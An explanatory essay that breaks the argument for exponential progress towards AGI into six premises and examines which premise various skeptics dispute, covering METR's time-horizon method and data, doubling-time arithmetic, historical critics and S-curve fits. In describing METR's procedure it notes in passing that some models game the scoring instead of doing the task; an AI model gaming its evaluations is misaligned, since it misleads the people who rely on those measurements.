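# Skeptics of exponential progress towards AGI: what they dispute and whether they are fairly described

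## The argument that AI is growing exponentially towards AGI

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means an AI system about as able as people across most cognitive tasks. Some people have in mind a system that could hold down an ordinary office job, others a system that could match the best specialist in every field. Superintelligence means AI far more able than the best humans at nearly every cognitive task. Many researchers, forecasters and executives expect AGI within years, often because, they argue, AI ability is growing exponentially, which means that the time it takes to double, its doubling time, stays constant. Some proponents of this argument welcome its conclusion and others dread it. A skeptic is someone who disputes at least one step of the argument, even if they accept all the others.

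The systems at issue are mostly large language models (LLMs), neural networks that developers train first to predict text and then to answer questions and carry out tasks. For years developers have improved them mainly by scaling, which means using more computation, more data and more parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). Researchers compare models on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers.

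An exponential curve also guided the chip industry. Gordon Moore, a cofounder of Intel, noticed that the density of components on a chip was doubling roughly every year and predicted that this would continue. According to *How do you measure an AI boom?* in The Indian Express, "Moore's Law" held for more than 50 years, though Moore lengthened the interval to two years in 1975.

### The six premises

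The full argument, from a growth rate to a changed world, has six premises:

1. Some measure of AI ability has been doubling at a steady interval.
2. The doubling will continue.
3. The measure tracks general ability.
4. Present methods can cover the remaining distance to AGI.
5. AI's own contribution to AI research will sustain or raise the rate.
6. AGI would transform society soon after it arrives.

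Premise 1 is about the past, and published measurements are direct evidence for or against it. The other premises are about the future or what the measurements mean. Continued doubling (premise 2) and the sufficiency of present methods (premise 4) seem similar, but one could be true without the other. In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus thinks that much of the recent advance probably came from symbolic tools that developers have added around the models, such as code interpreters and verification software, and less from scaling. If he is right, the curve could climb for years and still be little evidence of how far LLMs can go by themselves.

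Premise 5 is recursive self-improvement, which OpenAI's *Research acceleration* defines as the process by which AI accelerates the development of future AI systems. Recent evidence for it comes from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems. METR examined internal data at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR gave a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times and attributed roughly 80% of the speed-up to the use of AI. Outsiders can check little of this because, according to a note at the head of METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative.

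The conclusion "AGI soon" depends only on the first four premises. Someone can hold it while believing that AI does not speed up research and that hospitals, courts and firms would take decades to make use of AGI once they had it. Premise 5 can also compensate for a weakness in premise 2 or 4. If growth from chips and money slows, AI systems that do research might make up the difference, and if LLMs lack some essential idea, those systems might find it.

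"Superintelligence soon" depends most on premise 5. It needs only a weaker version of premise 3, in which the measure tracks ability at AI research but not necessarily at law or nursing. The blogger Zvi makes this narrower argument in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. He makes what he calls a naive extrapolation from METR's findings at Anthropic, under which full recursive self-improvement may be less than a year away. He fears this result, and he acknowledges that the estimates could be wrong or that bottlenecks could intervene. "Society transformed soon" needs premise 6 and either AGI or a less capable system that firms can already use widely.

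### How METR computes a time horizon

Proponents can cite many measures for premise 1, but one chart dominates the debate. It comes from METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), which has about 30 staff in Berkeley, California. The chart shows the length of task that AI systems can complete. The AI Futures Project, the group behind the *AI 2027* scenario, has called the chart "the best benchmark currently available for extrapolating to very capable AIs", a remark Witkin quotes in a critique, *Against the METR graph*.

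The chart is appealing partly because it avoids a defect of ordinary benchmarks. The research organisation Epoch AI explains in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* that bad and extremely bad models both score 0%, while good and extremely good models both score 100%. A benchmark separates models only when they score between these extremes, and models pass through that range quickly. Epoch AI responded by combining many benchmarks into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). METR instead measures tasks by how long they take humans. Time has no upper limit, so METR can in principle extend the scale by adding longer tasks.

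METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure, which begins by timing people on tasks. The suite contains over a hundred tasks, mainly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, each self-contained and automatically scored. METR hires skilled professionals, with about five years' relevant experience on average, gives them generally the same instructions and tools as the AI system, and asks them to finish as fast as they can. A task's length is the geometric mean of the successful times, so if one person takes one hour and another takes four, it counts as a two-hour task. Where METR has no reliable timings, it uses expert estimates or times from its own quality checks.

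METR then runs the model in a scaffold, software that lets the model use tools and manages the exchange between them. After adjusting the scaffold on a small group of practice tasks, METR has the model make six independent attempts at every task in the main suite, about 1,000 runs in all. Staff look for runs in which the model gamed the scoring instead of doing the work, and rescore them where necessary.

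The third step is a curve. For each model METR fits a logistic function, which turns the length of a task into a probability of success. In a simple form,

p(L) = 1 / (1 + (L/H)^b),

where L is the length of the task in human time, b sets how steeply success falls as tasks grow longer, and H is the 50% time horizon. When L equals H, the fraction is one half. Take an imaginary model with H at two hours and b at 1. The curve puts its success rate at 80% on half-hour tasks, 50% on two-hour tasks and 20% on eight-hour tasks. Its 80% horizon is therefore half an hour, a quarter of its 50% horizon. (This curve describes one model at one moment. It is a different thing from the S-curve over time, growth that looks exponential at first and then levels off, which many skeptics expect.)

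Finally METR plots each model's horizon against its release date.

A two-hour horizon measures the difficulty of tasks by how long they take people, and the model itself usually finishes such a task several times faster. The 50% success rate is an average across tasks, and the model's chances on individual tasks vary widely. When METR ran GPT-5 on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, the model always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The human times assume someone who has the right skills but is new to the project, such as a recent hire or a freelancer. METR would count a thousand separate one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, rather than as a thousand-hour task.

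### The series and its doubling times

*Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) lists METR's values from GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT, to Claude Opus 4.6. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) supplies the value for Claude Opus 4.5. The figure for the newest entry, GPT-6 Astra, comes from *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), which relays a report by The Information on METR's latest update.

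| Model | Release | 50% time horizon | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 2022 | about 30 seconds | Lee |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes | Lee |
| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes | Lee |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours | Lee |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | about 5 hours | Cotra |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours | Lee |
| Claude Mythos Preview | early 2026 | about 16 hours | Marcus |
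| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | about a working week | Faisal |

The later values are much less certain than the earlier ones. METR's 95% confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6 ran from about 5 to 66 hours, because the model solved some of the hardest tasks in the suite and left few failures from which to estimate an upper bound. When METR added Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it then had. Still, the overall rise is far larger than this uncertainty. Going from 4 minutes to a 40-hour week is a 600-fold increase, which is a little over nine doublings in 42 months, or about one every four and a half months.

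METR has published several doubling times, and much of the difference comes from the year in which the trend line starts. Its original paper, from March 2025, estimated about seven months for the period since 2019. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) re-estimated the time horizons of 14 models on a larger task suite. Most of the new values fell within the old confidence intervals, but the doubling time was 196 days for models since 2019, 131 days for models since 2023 and 89 days for models since 2024. In March 2026, METR corrected a statistical mistake in its measurements.

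The latest revision, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), was published on 20 November 2026 and uses much longer and more open-ended tasks. Faisal gives its doubling time as roughly 3.6 months. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays MIT Technology Review, gives four months for the earlier plot, so the pace has barely changed. The November update also found that models are weaker at work that calls for judgment, which bears on premise 3.

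Small differences in doubling time soon produce large differences in growth. A quantity that doubles every T months grows by a factor of 2^(12/T) in a year, which is about 3.3 if it doubles every seven months, 8 if every four months, and about 10 if every 3.6 months. Over two years, it grows about 11-fold if it doubles every seven months and 64-fold if every four.

The record does not fit the word "steady" in premise 1, but the error understates the proponents' case, because the doubling time has shortened on METR's own figures. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* also reports a clear acceleration in several measures around the arrival of reasoning models in 2024 (models that work through a problem at length before answering), though perhaps a smaller one on tasks whose answers are hard to check. The word "ability" raises a more basic doubt. The essay *General capability—and capabilities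 generally—have no good y-axis* argues that any claim of exponential improvement needs a scale on which one more unit always means the same amount of improvement, as a degree Celsius does for temperature, and that no measure of AI supplies one. Hours of human work do literally double, but the chart cannot show whether going from one hour to two is the same gain in ability as going from 20 hours to 40.

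The fit also can't settle premise 2. METR compared an exponential with a straight line and a hyperbola on models up to March 2025, and the exponential fitted far better. It rejects an S-curve because it has seen no slowdown. But METR also points out that the left side of an S-curve looks like an exponential, so tiny changes in the data produce very different estimates of its ceiling. The data so far could therefore fit both an exponential that will continue for another decade and an S-curve that will bend in two years.

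### From a line on a chart to a date

METR's chart usually has a logarithmic vertical axis, on which equal steps upwards multiply the value by the same factor, so exponential growth appears as a straight line. If the horizon is H₀ today and doubles every T months, after t months it is H₀ × 2^(t/T). Taking logarithms to base 2 gives log₂H₀ + t/T, a line with slope 1/T.

Extending the trend line gives a date for AGI only if someone chooses a threshold H*, a task length that counts as AGI or as good evidence for it. The waiting time is then T × log₂(H*/H₀). The table below applies this formula to three thresholds that a forecaster might pick, starting from 40 hours in November 2026.

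| Threshold | Doublings needed | Doubling every 4 months | Doubling every 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| One working month (160 hours) | 2 | July 2027 | January 2028 |
| One working year (2,000 hours) | 5.6 | October 2028 | March 2030 |
| A 40-year career (80,000 hours) | 11 | July 2030 | April 2033 |

If the time horizon doubles every four months, the choice of threshold alone moves the date by three years. METR's data give no reason to prefer one row over another. METR says that even an eight-hour horizon would not mean that AI can automate all jobs, since most jobs involve other people, accumulated context and results that no program can score.

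Forecasters also choose what success rate to require. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam reads the 80% horizon of Claude Mythos Preview as 4 hours, a quarter of its 50% horizon. Requiring 80% success instead of 50% therefore sets a forecast back by two doublings, or eight months if the horizon doubles every four months.

That delay is short, and the same arithmetic explains why proponents are often unconcerned by evidence that AI does worse outside the benchmark. Suppose AI's horizon in another line of work is a hundredth of its horizon on METR's tasks. If it grows equally fast there, it needs fewer than seven doublings to catch up, which takes about 27 months at the four-month pace. METR expects horizons to differ by several orders of magnitude across economically valuable work, but it has found similar exponential trends in the other domains it examined. So if AI performs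 poorly in real work, that mostly postpones the date. Slow growth there would weaken the argument more, and Naam claims to find it in OpenAI's internal data.

### Which premise the critic rejects

Because the argument has several steps, a reply to a critic can easily address a step the critic doesn't dispute. Naam grants that the famous charts may be "narrowly correct" as records of benchmark success but denies that they describe real research work, so he disputes premise 3. Marcus accepts, for the sake of argument, that METR made its graph carefully, but objects that it covers only software tasks, that 50% is a low bar, and that nobody knows whether the curve will keep going. Showing either of them another steep chart would not address these objections. Marcus also complains in passing that his essay "Deep learning is hitting a wall" was about the limits of pure scaling, a different subject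 from the forecaster Peter Wildeford's worry that Mythos had "broken" METR's graph.

In *The Frontier Is Much More Jagged Than You Think*, Hanania treats AI as a normal technology and prefers to judge it by market indicators. A critic writing as Mouthy Infidel replied that METR's horizons, the ECI and RE-Bench (a set of machine-learning research tasks) all show rapid exponential growth, and that extrapolating them suggests very short timelines. Someone who looks to markets can accept all of these measurements and still doubt that the trends lead to large economic effects. The reply restates premise 1 and adds premise 2, but does not address that doubt. Hanania is not wholly fair either. He describes the other camp as people who listen to what the industry's employees say, but the passage he quotes is about measurements.

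Some skeptics do dispute premise 1, or at least the main evidence for it. Witkin says it is hard to articulate what of substance METR's benchmark shows. He objects that its tasks are contrived and that its human timings come from a small, biased sample of people. Growth data are relevant to his objection, unlike Hanania's, but another doubling on the same chart would not persuade him. A proponent would have to defend the tasks and the timings, or show the same growth on a measure that METR did not build.

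## Who the skeptics are and which steps they dispute

A skeptic about the growth argument may still expect AGI, fear AI or use it every day. Long before METR made its chart, the label applied to people who agreed on little else. Two early critics, one writing in 1965 and the other in 2011, show how much skeptics can differ.

### Dreyfus and the first step

In 1957 Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI research, predicted that within ten years a computer would be world chess champion and would prove an important new theorem. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus compared such predictions with the results in *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence* (1965), and found that one branch of the field after another had begun with a striking success and then stalled. The chess program that Simon wrote with two colleagues lost its last official game, in 1960, to a ten-year-old novice. A researcher who had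 written a geometry program expected machines to be proving interesting theorems in number theory by 1963, but they weren't. Dreyfus considered machine translation the clearest failure, after five government agencies had spent about $16 million on it.

Dreyfus thought researchers had misread their early successes because they assumed that all intelligent activity lies on one continuum, so that each solved problem brings the harder ones closer. He believed the continuum had breaks in it. Computers did well at draughts and formal logic, where explicit rules cover everything that matters, but the meaning of everyday language depends on a context that nobody can spell out in full. People cope by staying vaguely aware of the whole situation, picking out what is essential and tolerating ambiguity, and Dreyfus argued that digital computers could do none of these. He expected little progress in chess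 either, because although its rules are explicit, it has far too many positions for a computer to go through them all. He thought significant advances in chess and language would require "computers of an entirely different sort".

Dreyfus compared the optimists to a man who climbs a tree to reach the moon and can report progress all the way to the top. Much later, in *A History of First Step Fallacies* (2012), he credited the logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel with the name "first step fallacy" for the mistake of treating limited early success as grounds for predicting final success. By then Dreyfus saw no reason to think that AI was possible at all.

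AI researchers were scornful of Dreyfus. Papert (1968), in *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus*, accused him of reviving an old game of inventing curious arguments. Papert's favourite of these arguments was that a computer-controlled arm could not move fast enough to play ping-pong.

The following decades counted against both Simon and Dreyfus. Simon's chess forecast came true 30 years late, when IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in 1997. Dreyfus had written that anyone willing to accept empirical evidence need only look at the promises and the results. His claim about digital computers failed that test, because Deep Blue was a digital computer and LLMs now translate and hold conversations on digital computers.

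His criticism of the programs of his day, which manipulated symbols according to explicit rules, has lasted better. Dreyfus and Dreyfus, an essay he wrote with his brother Stuart, contrasts that school with a rival that relied on statistics and took the brain as its model. LLMs are neural networks, so they descend from the rival school.

The first-step complaint also still has some force, though it shows only that success is not guaranteed. METR's series consists of many measured steps, so a proponent today has much more evidence than Simon had. But even accurate measurements show AGI getting closer only if they measure distance to AGI, which is premise 3.

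### Allen's brake and Kurzweil's reply

The inventor Ray Kurzweil made the best-known case for a "singularity", a point at which machine intelligence surpasses human abilities and the future becomes impossible to foresee. He predicted it for 2045 and expected computers to pass the Turing test, in which a machine must be indistinguishable from a person in conversation, by the end of the 2020s. According to AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near*, he made a bet on the 2029 date for the test.

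In October 2011 Paul Allen, a cofounder of Microsoft, and the computer scientist Mark Greaves replied to Kurzweil in MIT Technology Review with *The Singularity Isn't Near*. Allen and Greaves (2011) thought a singularity might one day occur but would be "a very long time coming". They therefore rejected Kurzweil's date but still considered a singularity possible, which Dreyfus had come to doubt.

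According to AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn’t Near*, Allen argued that human-level AI needs software as well as fast hardware. Researchers could get that software by understanding the brain in detail, copying a brain, or building something equivalent from scratch. Allen thought all of these unlikely by 2045 because of what he called a "complexity brake". As scientists learn more about the brain, each new level turns out to be more complicated, so further progress gets harder. He thought the same was true of AI research. AI Impacts objects that he offered no comparable measurements of progress, which are needed to tell whether slow progress over a long distance will miss a particular date.

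In *Kurzweil responds*, Kurzweil (2011) first complained that Allen had apparently not read his book, since Allen's article cited only an essay from 2001. The complaint had substance, because Kurzweil's theory already allowed for slowdowns. As Fisher and Severini (2025) summarise it in *Making AI Inevitable*, each technology follows an S-curve and levels off, but another then takes over and climbs more steeply, so overall progress stays exponential. To refute this, Allen needed to identify something that would also slow the arrival of successor technologies.

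Kurzweil's main forecast remains open because its date, 2045, is still ahead, and the publisher's description of one of his later books repeats that date. Allen's account of the routes, though, has held up poorly. LLMs came from building systems from scratch, without a detailed understanding of the brain, and any slowdown in neuroscience did little to delay them. He might still be right that some later obstacle gets harder as researchers get closer to it.

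### Two classifications

Casey Newton, a technology journalist, divided people who worry about AI into those who think it is real and dangerous and those who think it is fake. Benjamin Riley, a self-described AI skeptic, responded in December 2024 with a longer list. Cognitive Resonance's *Who and What comprise AI Skepticism?* describes nine groups, though not all that exist. They include critics of AI in art and in schools, linguists and neuroscientists, and people who explain or probe how the models work. Gary Marcus has his own group because he would fit into several others. Four of the groups bear most directly on the growth argument.

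The cognitive scientists include Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute and François Chollet, formerly of Google. They regard LLMs as good at matching patterns but relatively weak at reasoning, forming abstractions and generalising to new problems. Most doubt that more data and computation will be enough to produce AGI, so they dispute premise 4. Many are still fairly optimistic about improving AI by other means, and many think AGI is achievable.

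Riley names another group after DAIR, a research institute that Timnit Gebru founded, and places the linguist Emily Bender in it. People in this group see AI as the latest in a long line of technologies used as tools of oppression, and they worry about it because they take its power seriously. DAIR's statement of purpose is that AI "is not inevitable" and that people can prevent its harms. This challenges the habit of treating the whole sequence as something that happens to society, when firms and governments choose whether to pay for the next step. It does not single out any one premise.

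Riley's "neo-Luddites", such as the journalists Ed Zitron and Brian Merchant, object to Silicon Valley and to the business model of generative AI. They think AI may soon fade as the metaverse did. If they are right about the business model, that casts doubt on premise 2, because someone has to finance each new generation of models.

The "Princeton School" is named after the university of Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who wrote *AI Snake Oil*. Its members like AI and think it is powerful. They worry about particular uses, such as predicting who will become a criminal, and they favour evidence and ordinary regulation over preparing for catastrophe. They mainly dispute premise 6.

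Some of the other people on Riley's list need not dispute any premise. A novelist can believe that AGI will arrive in 2028 and still want machines kept out of literature. Teachers worry about AI because it works well enough for students to let it think for them. These people are skeptical of AI's value or uses, and a chart showing rapid progress gives them more to worry about.

Fisher and Severini, two political scientists at Georgetown University, sort people by what they think anyone can know about the future. Their "transformationalists" believe that AGI is coming and will transform society, and their "skeptics" doubt it. They divide each camp into a strong and a weak form. They count Kurzweil and OpenAI's Sam Altman as strong transformationalists, who consider the transformation inevitable, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom as a weak one, who considers it likely.

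A weak skeptic accepts long-range forecasting but disputes the rate or the model. Theodore Modis, for example, supplied much of the data in Kurzweil's 2005 book and then argued that the same trends were S-curves. Kurzweil replied that they disagreed only about how long the curves would take to level off. An S-curve is no safer than an exponential if the forecaster puts the ceiling in the wrong place. In 2005 Modis fitted an S-curve to internet adoption and expected it to level off at about 72% of the population, an estimate he described as notional. US adoption is now about 92% and still rising.

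Strong skeptics think that nobody can make meaningful long-range predictions about technology, or that nearer-term questions should come first. Fisher and Severini count among them the philosopher Margaret Boden and the economist Daron Acemoglu, who deliberately limited his estimate of AI's economic effects to ten years. History gives this view some support. At the start of the 20th century, the historian Henry Adams extrapolated from the doubling of coal extraction to a general law of acceleration and concluded that progress would become "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest.

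A "strong" skeptic may make a smaller claim about AI than a "weak" one. Boden only has to show that nobody knows, whereas Modis has to show that growth will slow down. But Boden's position also rules out confidence that AGI is far away. The roboticist Rodney Brooks runs into this difficulty in *An Analogy For The State Of AI*, where he says that human-level intelligence will be out of reach "for a long, long time" and also that nobody knows for how long. The two statements are compatible if he means that there is a minimum wait but no known maximum. The minimum is still a forecast, and it needs evidence as much as Kurzweil's forecast does.

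Underneath the dispute Fisher and Severini find three questions:

- Is intelligence possible outside biology, and could anyone recognise it?
- Over what period can anyone sensibly predict technology?
- Will innovations outpace the bottlenecks that hold progress back?

Growth speeds up if innovations outpace bottlenecks, stagnates if innovations fall behind, and stays roughly steady if the two keep pace. Evidence cited for the bottlenecks includes research by Nicholas Bloom and colleagues, which suggests that research productivity halves about every 13 years.

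Fisher and Severini conclude that science cannot settle these questions and that transformationalists carry a heavy burden because they must answer all of them favourably. That is a good objection to Kurzweil, who extends his law back to the Big Bang. It has less force against someone who extends METR's line by two years, who needs premise 2 to hold only for that short time and doesn't need a theory of history. New measurements can also prove that forecast wrong within months, so this part of the dispute is more empirical than Fisher and Severini allow.

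### Where current critics part company

The table shows which of the six premises each of nine critics, or pairs of critics, mainly disputes. They may not accept the premises missing from their rows. The entries for Marcus, Naam, Brooks and Acemoglu are based on their own words. The others are less reliable because they are based on descriptions by sympathetic writers. The descriptions of Mitchell, Chollet and Narayanan come from The Algorithmic Bridge, a newsletter whose author sides with AI's optimists but admires its better critics.

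| Critic | Disputes | Main ground | View of AGI or of AI's dangers | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gary Marcus | 2, 3, 4 | Scaling is a trend, not a law; LLMs fail outside their training | AGI may be the wrong goal for now; stresses present harms | Marcus; R&D World |
| Ramez Naam | 3 | Benchmarks misdescribe real research work | Grants that the charts may be right about benchmarks | Naam |
| Rodney Brooks | 4 | Today's methods are like winged aircraft aimed at the moon | Human-level AI is far off, at an unknown date | Brooks |
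| Daron Acemoglu | 5, 6 | Imitating people will not yield better-than-human results | Warns against "AI hype" | Fisher and Severini |
| François Chollet | 4 | LLMs handle only what resembles their training data | Is building an alternative | The Algorithmic Bridge |
| Melanie Mitchell | 4 | "Reasoning" models lean heavily on memorisation | Asks what general intelligence means | The Algorithmic Bridge |
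| Yann LeCun | 4 | LLMs are too limited | AGI may come through other breakthroughs | Cognitive Resonance |
| Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor | 6 | Frictions outside the laboratory prevent a sudden leap | AI can do harm but will not kill everyone | The Algorithmic Bridge; Cognitive Resonance |
| Emily Bender | No single premise | AI's advance is a choice | AI is dangerous, as are the firms that promote it | Cognitive Resonance |

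Premise 4 has the most critics, including many of the skeptics who are most hopeful about AI. Chollet defines intelligence as the ability to acquire new skills, as distinct from skill at a task. His company, Ndea, is trying to combine the intuition of LLMs with a search for programs that solve unfamiliar problems. LeCun, who shared a Turing Award for his work on neural networks, also expects progress to come from a different approach, and Riley calls him "adjacent" to the skeptics. If either of them succeeded, AGI could arrive as soon as proponents expect, but through an approach favored by a skeptic.

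Nobody in the table mainly disputes premise 1. Witkin, who questions METR's tasks and timings, comes closest among the critics discussed so far.

Marcus disputes more of the argument than anyone else listed. In an October 2025 lecture at the Royal Society in London, reported by R&D World, he said that scaling laws are "empirical observations, like Moore's Law. And Moore's Law ran out". The comparison also helps his opponents, because Moore's Law lasted for half a century and the argument for AGI depends on scaling continuing for only a few more years. He also cited Meta's Llama 4 and OpenAI's GPT-5 as signs that scaling was fading. METR's horizons have kept climbing since GPT-5, which is evidence against a general slowdown, though Marcus can reply that much of the gain came from added tools.

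People on both sides acknowledge foolish errors like those Marcus cites, such as a model drawing five hands when asked for three. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, told an interviewer in 2026 that AI was "very jagged" and still struggled with some very basic tasks. He also said he was "70 to 80%" of the way to AGI and expected it within a couple of years. Marcus thinks these failures follow from the design of LLMs, while Brockman expects later models to overcome them.

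Acemoglu's claim is limited to work where there is no good information about the desired outcome, so a model has to learn from what people did in similar cases. When a program can check the answer, a model can learn from its own attempts, and his objection doesn't apply in the same way.

Some critics dispute only the end of the argument. doc.surf's *technological singularity*, an encyclopedia entry, lists the psychologist Steven Pinker and Gordon Moore, whose law Kurzweil used as his template, among those who doubt that a singularity or an "explosion" of intelligence is plausible. Doubting an explosion means disputing premise 5, but it leaves open whether AI will match people at most tasks.

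Few of these critics reject the concept of AGI outright. The philosophers John Searle and Colin McGinn came close in the 1980s, when they argued that nobody understood intelligence or consciousness well enough to build either. Marcus's doubt is more practical. He prefers specialised systems such as AlphaFold 3, which predicts the structures of biological molecules, and says that "maybe we don't need AGI right now". Proponents, meanwhile, have loosened the term. Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, said AGI had been achieved, using a definition that an AI agent could meet by making one briefly popular app worth a billion dollars. But he put the chance of 100,000 such agents building Nvidia at zero. A skeptic could agree that an agent might make such an app and that the agents couldn't build Nvidia, and dispute only whether making the app amounts to AGI.

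People sometimes change sides. Richard Sutton wrote "The Bitter Lesson", an essay that many proponents of scaling cite for its claim that methods that use more computation win in the end. R&D World reports that he has since turned against LLMs and praised Marcus for making the case against them first. Sutton's change of mind concerns premise 4, and a person can give up on LLMs without giving up on AGI or on the value of more computation. The word "skeptic" also doesn't suit everyone it is applied to. In a comment under The Algorithmic Bridge's essay, someone who appears to be one of the three researchers it praises asked to be thought of as an "AI scientist", since testing claims is a scientist's job.

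## Will the growth continue?

If growth continues at its past rate, the numbers soon become enormous. In *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence*, O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues (2026) extended METR's seven-month doubling trend to 2030 and projected AI about 5,000 times more capable than GPT-4 and 200 times more capable than GPT-5. They note that nobody yet knows whether the trend applies to real-world tasks. Their forecast also depends on premise 2, that the doubling will continue.

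### What an early curve can show

Gary Marcus says that very few exponential processes continue indefinitely, and he calls the mistake of assuming that they will the "trillion pound baby fallacy". A baby may double its weight in its first four months, but nobody expects it to keep doubling every few months until it leaves for college. A seven-pound baby that doubled its weight every four months would pass a trillion pounds at the age of 12. In May 2026 Marcus applied the phrase to a forecast that Anthropic would have $2 trillion in revenue in 2030, and then to people alarmed by METR's chart.

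He lists several things that could stop this growth. Energy or chips could run short. Developers may be "benchmarkmaxxing", or teaching to the test, by building tools around software design, and those gains may run out. Formal verification, in which a program checks whether an answer is right, helps with code and mathematics but may help less with problems whose answers a program can't check. Current approaches may also be unable to fix some weaknesses, such as hallucinations (confident false statements).

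Any of these could slow the growth, but the list includes no estimate of when. The baby example is persuasive because everyone knows roughly how big adults get, and therefore that the doubling must stop within a year or two. Nobody knows how capable AI can eventually become, so we can't tell in the same way when its growth will stop.

A worked example shows how little the early part of a curve reveals about its ceiling. Suppose a model's time horizon starts at one hour and doubles every four months. Compare this with an S-curve that starts at the same point and the same pace but has a ceiling of K hours:

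S(t) = K / (1 + (K − 1) × 2^(−t/4)),

where t is the time in months. With K at 1,000 hours, the two curves give these horizons:

| Time elapsed | Exponential (hours) | S-curve with a ceiling of 1,000 hours |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 8 | 7.9 |
| 2 years | 64 | 60 |
| 3 years | 512 | 339 |
| 4 years | 4,096 | 804 |
| 5 years | 32,768 | 970 |

The S-curve's growth rate falls in proportion to how much of the ceiling it has reached. At 100 hours, a tenth of the ceiling, it is still growing 90% as fast as the exponential. After three years the two curves differ by a factor of 1.5, whereas METR's confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6 spanned a factor of 13. The measured horizons also depend on statistical choices. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026) refits METR's public data with other models of success and failure, one of which predicts the results better overall than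 the baseline method and gives different horizons.

So the data after two years can't justify either ruling out a plateau or announcing one. A higher ceiling would also delay the bend less than optimists might expect. If the ceiling were 10,000 hours instead of 1,000, the bend would come only 13 months later, because exponential growth covers a factor of ten in 3.3 doublings.

Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, fitted an S-curve to METR's time horizons for 15 leading models, the latest from November 2025. The curve's inflection point, where the yearly gain in hours stops growing, fell on 6 June 2025, eight months before they published. METR had also tried an S-curve and found an inflection point far in the future. The results may differ because METR fits its trend to the logarithm of the horizon, so that every doubling counts equally, while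 Ge and colleagues minimised the error in the horizon itself, which gives the last few models most of the influence on the fit.

The S-curve that Ge and colleagues fitted soon failed. This type of curve reaches half its ceiling at the inflection point. GPT-5 had a horizon of about three hours in August 2025, so the fit implied a ceiling below six hours. Claude Opus 4.6, released the same month as the paper, reached about 12 hours. On the earlier data, the S-curve had by far the smallest error of the five curves they compared, less than a tenth of the error of METR's exponential.

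The paper's second model treats an AI model's ability as the product of two S-curves, one for the underlying LLM and one for the reasoning that developers have trained into models since 2024. Ge and colleagues prove that a product of staggered S-curves can keep growing much like an exponential until the last of them flattens. This resembles Kurzweil's theory of successive technologies, but they don't assume a successor will always appear. In their fit, the curve for the underlying LLMs passed its inflection point in November 2024, and the curve for reasoning would do so in June 2026. They forecast that ability would stay close to METR's trend until about July 2026 and then level off unless someone found another breakthrough as large as reasoning. METR's later results show no such levelling. Even so, a straight line on METR's chart could reflect a few separate inventions, in which case a forecaster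 who extends it is betting on more of them.

### Alexander's reply and his rule of thumb

In May 2026 the blogger Scott Alexander answered the argument from S-curves in *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, published on Astral Codex Ten ("sigmoid" is another word for S-curve). He grants that every exponential eventually bends, but he objects to people using this as a reason to think AI progress will bend before it reaches some alarming level, because it gives no information about timing.

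Alexander's examples are forecasters who predicted too early that a trend would level off. The United Nations kept predicting that falling birth rates would level off in countries where they went on falling. Energy forecasters expected the growth of solar power to flatten year after year, and it didn't. His leading example is Ge and colleagues, who fitted an S-curve that the next model released exceeded. He treats that curve as a prediction, but they called it a plausible alternative and said that continued exponential growth was also plausible. However, they also wrote in their abstract that "the data does not support exponential growth", which is a stronger claim than any fit to such data could establish.

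A collection of famous failed forecasts doesn't show how often trends continue after skeptics predict they will stop, because nobody collects the plateaus that forecasters predicted correctly. Alexander himself describes one trend that stopped, the airspeed record. It rose through three or four generations of engine to about 3,500 km/h, and then nobody had enough reason to pay for the next generation.

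He thinks the best way to predict how long a trend will last is to understand the process behind it, as an epidemiologist does with an outbreak. For someone who knows nothing about the process, he proposes Lindy's Law, the rule that a process will on average continue for about as long as it already has. He compares this to finding a geyser with a sign saying that it last erupted ten minutes ago. An eruption within the hour is a good bet, because a visitor who arrives at a random moment is unlikely to have come at the very end of a long cycle. It would be a terrible bet if the last eruption had been 100,000 years ago.

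Alexander dates the era of scaling from 2019, which gives the trend about seven more years and a 22% chance of ending within two. The 22% figure comes from a Pareto distribution, under which a trend of age A has an A/(A + s) chance of lasting at least s more years. A seven-year-old trend therefore has a 7/9, or 78%, chance of lasting at least two more. The seven-year estimate is the median. The average is infinite because a few trends last extremely long.

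The answer depends heavily on the starting date. O'Neill and colleagues date the rapid growth in training computation from 2010, and the rule gives a 16-year-old trend only an 11% chance of ending within two years. But Alexander also says that a trend's age should be counted from when it last changed shape. METR's doubling time shortened around 2024, which makes the present trend about two years old and raises the chance to 50%. The rule can't predict whether the next change will be a slowdown or an acceleration, and the last one was an acceleration.

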